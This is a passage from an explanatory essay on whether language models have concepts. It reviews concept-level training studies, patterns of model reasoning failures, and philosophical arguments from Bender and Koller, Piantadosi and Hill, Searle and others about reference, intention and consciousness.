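Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these studies, *Beyond Tokens*. They trained Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences, using synonyms or more general terms for each noun. They report that concept training beat next-token training on all seven benchmarks, but their detailed results are more mixed. A model trained on ordinary tokens had the best score on one test of entailment (87.2 per cent, compared with 85.5 for the best concept model) and tied for the best on hate speech. They also compared 32 concept-trained versions with only eight token-trained ones, which gave the concept method more chances to produce a high score. The word sets were imperfect too. The paper gives "pie" as a synonym for "cake", and a model that treats the two as interchangeable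 has a worse concept of cake.

Zhang and colleagues used better controls. They trained nine models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on two million tokens. For training targets, they took each model's 100 most probable next words and kept those that could replace the original noun, verb or adjective without changing the meaning. The concept-trained models agreed better with human ratings of similarity and did better on questions that require factual knowledge, but they did not improve on common-sense questions and became slightly worse at predicting text overall. Models trained with random sets of words did worse than those trained with real synonyms, so the benefit came from the meanings and not just from having more than one target.

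Conceptizer uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts for all models. Language models and a dictionary database supply synonyms for words in real sentences, another language model removes those that don't fit, and a program merges overlapping groups. In addition to using the usual next-token loss, training then rewards the model for the total probability it gives to each concept. Across nine models, Conceptizer did better than the alternatives in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment, and about as well as they did on common sense.

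Dragonevskiy changed the objective differently, by adding a penalty when a model gives the same claim different probabilities in two formats or gives a claim and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average difference between formats from 0.23 to 0.08 without reducing its factual accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference fell by about half, but one of four training runs ruined the model's accuracy.

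The gains suggest that training on single tokens is an inefficient way to teach concepts, not that it prevents a model from learning them. Zhang and colleagues found their synonyms among the model's own predictions, and in one version of the method they used the model's internal vectors to select them. The model must therefore already have had much of the information about which words share a meaning. All these studies started from models already trained on next-token prediction, so they can't show what a model would learn from concept targets alone.

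A set of interchangeable words is also only part of a concept. It helps a model treat different wordings alike, but knowing that "vixen" and "female fox" are interchangeable isn't enough to infer that a vixen is a mammal. Shani, a co-author of three of these studies, similarly says that concept-based designs in general give a model explicit units of meaning but don't guarantee that it will combine them by reusable rules.

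### Lacking a concept or holding it unreliably

People also misapply concepts that they can define. Many can explain the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's answers to everyday reasoning questions with those of 42 open models. People were more accurate on questions that the models answered more confidently, by about five percentage points per standard deviation of model confidence, even after controlling for how common the wording was.

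If people and models fail on the same questions, those failures can't show that models lack the concept unless they also show that people lack it. But this argument covers only failures that people share, so it doesn't apply when a model defines a rhyme scheme, breaks it and recognises the mistake, unless people who understand the scheme do this about as often.

The pattern of failures is more informative than how many there are:

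| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model does well on familiar cases but only guesses on new ones | It lacks the concept |
| It does worse on unusual cases, but far better than guessing | It holds the concept unreliably |
| It recovers when reminded of something it can already state | It has the concept but doesn't always use it |
| It draws the same wrong boundary in every task | It has a different concept |

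The cipher results fit the second pattern. The network that predicted orbits is closer to the first, because its formula for the force differed between samples of solar systems. Some failures of stronger models are harder to classify. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models including GPT-5 had to learn a new structure from the prompt. They did fairly well when the structure was a line but much worse when it was a two-dimensional grid.

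Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether reminding a model what a character knows helps it predict what the character will do. A story might describe a man who hasn't noticed that his wallet has fallen out of his pocket. One question asks whether he knows the wallet is missing, and another asks whether he will join the queue to pay or go back to look for it. Llama-3.1-8B answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4 per cent of the time and the second kind only 28.9 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the low score. Reminding the model what the character knew raised its score on the second kind of question to 63.2 per cent.

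The model could already state the information in the reminder, so some of its failures came from not using information it had. But 63.2 per cent isn't far above guessing, and the model is a small one from 2024. Worked examples raised the score to 66 per cent but lowered the model's score for judging whether the character's behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14 per cent. A better understanding of belief should have improved both scores. Saxena and colleagues also point out that recovery doesn't prove that the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

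Testing a model repeatedly on the same rule is another way to distinguish the two. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids for each of their puzzles. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it entirely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of puzzles. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would have done so in only about 1 per cent. The actual figure is between the two, which suggests that the models had a firm grasp of some rules and an unreliable grasp of others.

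A model's behaviour doesn't always show whether it lacks a concept or has one that another mechanism overrides. Researchers have observed an override inside a model, where the circuit that handles the form of syllogisms works correctly but mechanisms that respond to plausibility override it. The same kind of study could examine a model that defines the ABAB rhyme scheme and then writes a poem that breaks it. If the state that represents the scheme is inactive while the model writes the poem, the model has failed to apply the concept. If the state is active and suppressing a competing mechanism is enough to restore the rhyme, the model was applying the concept but the competing mechanism determined the word.

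## Objections about text, intentions and consciousness

Some people would deny that a model has concepts even if it applied every concept reliably. They say that it has learned only from text, means nothing by its words, or experiences nothing. These objections often appear alongside the argument about next-token prediction, but they would apply just as well to a model trained on a different task.

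### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what people use them to communicate. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs that go together. "Open the window!", for instance, goes with the wish that the listener open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A system trained only on text sees the expressions but never the intents.

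Their thought experiment begins with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs and chat through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. O learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts.

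One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O can handle small talk, because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and A would have noticed the deception if the bear hadn't killed her.

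The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about reference. The prediction depends heavily on what O has overheard. If the cable had also carried a survival manual, O might have sent useful advice about sticks without having seen one. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a network doesn't have to memorise every response. The one that learned modular addition correctly answered sums it had never seen. The claim about reference is harder to dismiss, because O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects however much it overheard.

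Bender and Koller attribute the problem to what the training data leaves out. Their argument also applies to BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. In another of their examples, a model is trained on a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expect it to fail whatever training task is used for the photographs.

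They also accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with suitable other data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers meant. A model could learn from captioned photographs by next-token prediction if a program first converted the pictures to tokens. So their objection applies to training on text alone, whatever the training objective, and may not apply to next-token prediction on text combined with such data.

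They argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run them, but they also concede that public code includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. They think a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Jin and Rinard's model is evidence against this, since it learned to track a robot from before-and-after grids without any special equipment. Text can therefore supply evidence about a thing it describes if the thing can itself be written in symbols, which is true of a grid but not of a coconut.

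Bender and Koller also discuss models that learn translation from separate bodies of text in two languages. If such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could therefore accept that Llama-2-7b has a single state for "child" in several languages, and can combine it with a new language, but still deny that the model has learned what "child" means. Their objection is about reference and communication, which the working definition of manipulating a concept doesn't require.

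### The postage stamp

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious object to point to, and nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but people understand both expressions. They can also reason that if there were a King of San Francisco, he would live in the Presidio.

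Their main example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a stamp could also be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. No one could have considered all these cases when learning the word, so a list of things it refers to can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, so the concept depends on its relations to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. So when credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

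This is a version of conceptual role semantics. If it is right, Piantadosi and Hill argue, nobody can tell what a system's internal states mean from its architecture, training data or objective, because none of these shows how the states relate to one another. They think text can teach a model the right relations because human concepts shaped the text, just as we can infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite mathematical work on reconstructing a system with several dimensions from measurements of only one. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and speed, but we can recover both from its positions at regular intervals, because the differences between successive positions reveal the speed.

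If the reply is right, the training objective can't show whether a model has the right relations, so people who think models have concepts can't cite it as evidence either. Piantadosi and Hill accept this and treat the question as empirical. Their evidence is mostly that models succeed at tasks which require relating concepts correctly, and that similarities between models' internal representations of words match people's judgments. Experiments that intervene on models' internal states, most of them done later, are better evidence.

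A critic could accept everything said about stamps and still insist that at least some concepts must be connected directly to the world. People who have never handled a glass stamp have handled letters and money. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that such contact matters, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They say that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept *coconut*, such as what coconuts look like, just as people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition lacked part of the concept *water*.

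Millière and Buckner raise a more general difficulty. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole web, a change anywhere in it could change every meaning, so two people who disagree about postal rates might not share the concept of a stamp. They also think it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns are inferences or only simulate them.

### Borrowed reference

Another reply is that reference matters, but a speaker can borrow it from other people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recount an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first learns of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. She is wrong, since Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's training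 text likewise consists of words with a history of meaningful use, not bare forms.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe two attempts to avoid this requirement. Steffen Koch argues that models are built to continue past patterns of use, and that this design can replace the intention. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a name.

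If borrowing works, it answers the octopus objection, but it doesn't show much about concepts. Lucy refers to Peano even though her only belief about him is wrong. A model could likewise refer to Peano without being able to draw any correct conclusion about him.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models rely on content that people have already connected to the world, but conclude that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. In their formal framework, people learn about the world through experience as well as texts, while a model has only what people have written. The framework defines training as any process that turns a dataset into a model, without reference to the loss, so the conclusion would be the same for any training objective.

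### Newly invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea of borrowed meaning. They begin with what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs or intentions. If the wind blows a page of a biography into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

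Models also write new sentences, which is harder to explain. A program that draws single words at random from a text might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, because nothing connects the words. By contrast, a program that swaps one name for another in a real sentence could produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. They argue that modern models preserve a similar property, intelligibility, because they write intelligible text when trained on it and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

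Their account doesn't easily explain names that a model invents. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there had used the name for him. In a stronger version, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

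Perhaps the intentions of some person give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intentions | Problem |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during post-training | Models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and can probably invent names too |
| The model's developers | Two teams could build the same model, one for chatting and one for measuring the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred |
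| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A reader can also find a meaning in letters made by the wind |

A simpler explanation is that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists would naturally conclude this, since they hold that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever assuming so is an accurate, powerful and convenient way to explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald count the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the alternative view that ordinary model text has borrowed meaning while invented names refer to nothing.

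The Starlight example is relevant to concepts whichever answer is right. To state true facts about Robespierre as Starlight, a model has to keep track of him without using his usual name. Researchers could look for a state that represents Robespierre while the model writes about Starlight, and replace it with a state for another revolutionary, much as they replaced Texas with California. If the model then stated facts about the other revolutionary, it would be relying on a concept of Robespierre, even if the name "Marion Starlight" referred to nobody.

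### What text leaves out

Experiments can test whether learning from text alone leaves gaps in a model's concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. People had rated each word on scales such as how pleasant it is, how easy it is to imagine, and how strongly they experience it through touch, taste or leg movements. The models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features and only minimally on movement features. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual features.

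An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives figures for two OpenAI models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the words in the same order as people did:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
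| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, as one would expect if the images helped. But the two models probably differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Both had also had post-training, so the figures don't describe base models. Still, the pattern fits the view that the gaps come from the data. If images did help, they added information that the text had not supplied, which does not require abandoning prediction.

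Models may be able to recover some of the missing information without any sensory input. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. Those ratings are only numbers, so the models may have learned to make better use of information they already had about bodies and senses. Or they may have learned only how people use the scale.

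Other comparisons have had mixed results. Ningyu Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, report that language prediction alone can produce conceptual representations that match both people's judgments and patterns of brain activity. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a word, and found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models in how they ground abstract concepts. Producing properties unprompted may reveal differences that choosing a number on a scale does not, which could explain why models did worse on abstract words than the ratings might have suggested.

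A concept with missing sensory features is still a concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* notes that people born blind can understand colour and respond to it much as sighted people do. Someone who has never seen red lacks part of what most people associate with it, but can still know that ripe tomatoes are red. The findings are therefore good evidence that text-trained models don't have concepts exactly as people do, but weak evidence that they have no concepts.

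### Meaning something by a word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their premise that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning largely with examples. In the main one, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes that she means the sports equipment. Most people would nevertheless judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps determine which kind of bat her word is about, even when every listener takes it to mean the other kind.

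Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this argument from ambiguous words to whole languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so a speaker's intention is needed to settle which variety of English she is speaking. Without any intentions, marks and sounds could belong to countless possible languages. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, the ant would have said nothing about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people interpret a chatbot's answers as they might interpret the ant's trail, by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. They call the result "ersatz" meaning, and accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

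This premise applies to ants, the wind and any computer program, whatever its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the training task only to argue that language models lack suitable intentions.

Whether a system's outputs have literal meaning is a separate question from whether it manipulates concepts. A model could still handle concepts internally even if its outputs are meaningless, just as someone who hums while working out where a bat is hiding is using a concept of a bat, although the humming means nothing. Conversely, a photocopier can produce a meaningful page about bats without having any concepts.

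On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita's intention can be implicit, and it consists in her thought about the animal explaining why she says "bat". If a model had one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first state caused it to write "bat", it would have at least part of what they require for an implicit intention, though they also require beliefs about what the word means and how others are likely to take it. They deny that models have such states, partly because they think models can't acquire concepts from their training data. A sceptic therefore can't use the lack of intentions as independent evidence that models lack concepts.

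### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. As Bender and Koller summarise it, a person who doesn't speak Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following fixed rules for consulting a library of books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but nobody and nothing inside it does. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

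Nothing in the story has been trained to predict anything. The person would understand just as little whether the rules came from a programmer, from next-token training or from training on a different task. If the argument is sound, it applies to every program, including ones that most people would not call autocomplete.

A well-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. The working definition of manipulating a concept makes this reply more precise. If the books list an answer for every possible question, the room is a lookup table and has no concepts. But the rules might instead require the person to write a certain mark whenever a question concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, however it is phrased, and to combine that mark with others to work out the answer. Replacing it with the mark for another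 bridge would then change the answer to match that bridge. The mark would pass the tests for tracking, causal use and recombination, even though the person writing it would not know what it stood for.

Someone who shares Searle's intuition will say that this still isn't understanding, often because the model seems to lack the experience of grasping what a sentence means. In that case, the disagreement is about whether using a concept requires consciousness.

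### Concepts and experience

Some researchers hold that genuine representation occurs only in conscious, deliberate activities such as planning and imagining, a view Millière and Buckner mention. On this view, an unconscious network has no representations and therefore no concepts, however it was trained.

Masley (2026) defends the opposite view in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a system at once. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither, and that where they do depend on consciousness, they depend only on aspects of access consciousness that current AI models can reproduce. He compares "thinking" to "lifting". Only people and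 animals used to lift things, but we now accept that forklifts lift things too, even though they feel nothing.

Academic philosophers defend similar positions. Lederman and Mahowald hold that on many theories rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and intentions, and that interpretationism doesn't require something to be conscious to have them. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject very demanding accounts of reasoning because much reasoning may happen unconsciously or in other animals. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models mean anything, don't base their argument on consciousness.

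If concepts don't require experience, finding them in a model is not evidence that it has experiences. According to Millière and Buckner, there is an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, although 67 per cent of US adults in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Some experts think consciousness depends on the biology of living bodies. Others think a computer could be conscious but that transformers lack features such as feedback loops or a "global workspace" that shares information between specialised parts.

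Evidence that a model manipulates concepts does not settle whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Chalmers ties moral status to consciousness in the lecture where he compares training with evolution. On that view, even a rich concept of pain would not give a model moral status if the model felt nothing. Someone who ties moral status to desires instead would need evidence about the model's goals. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's argument that having desires requires acquiring a coherent set of goals through learning, whereas most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers.
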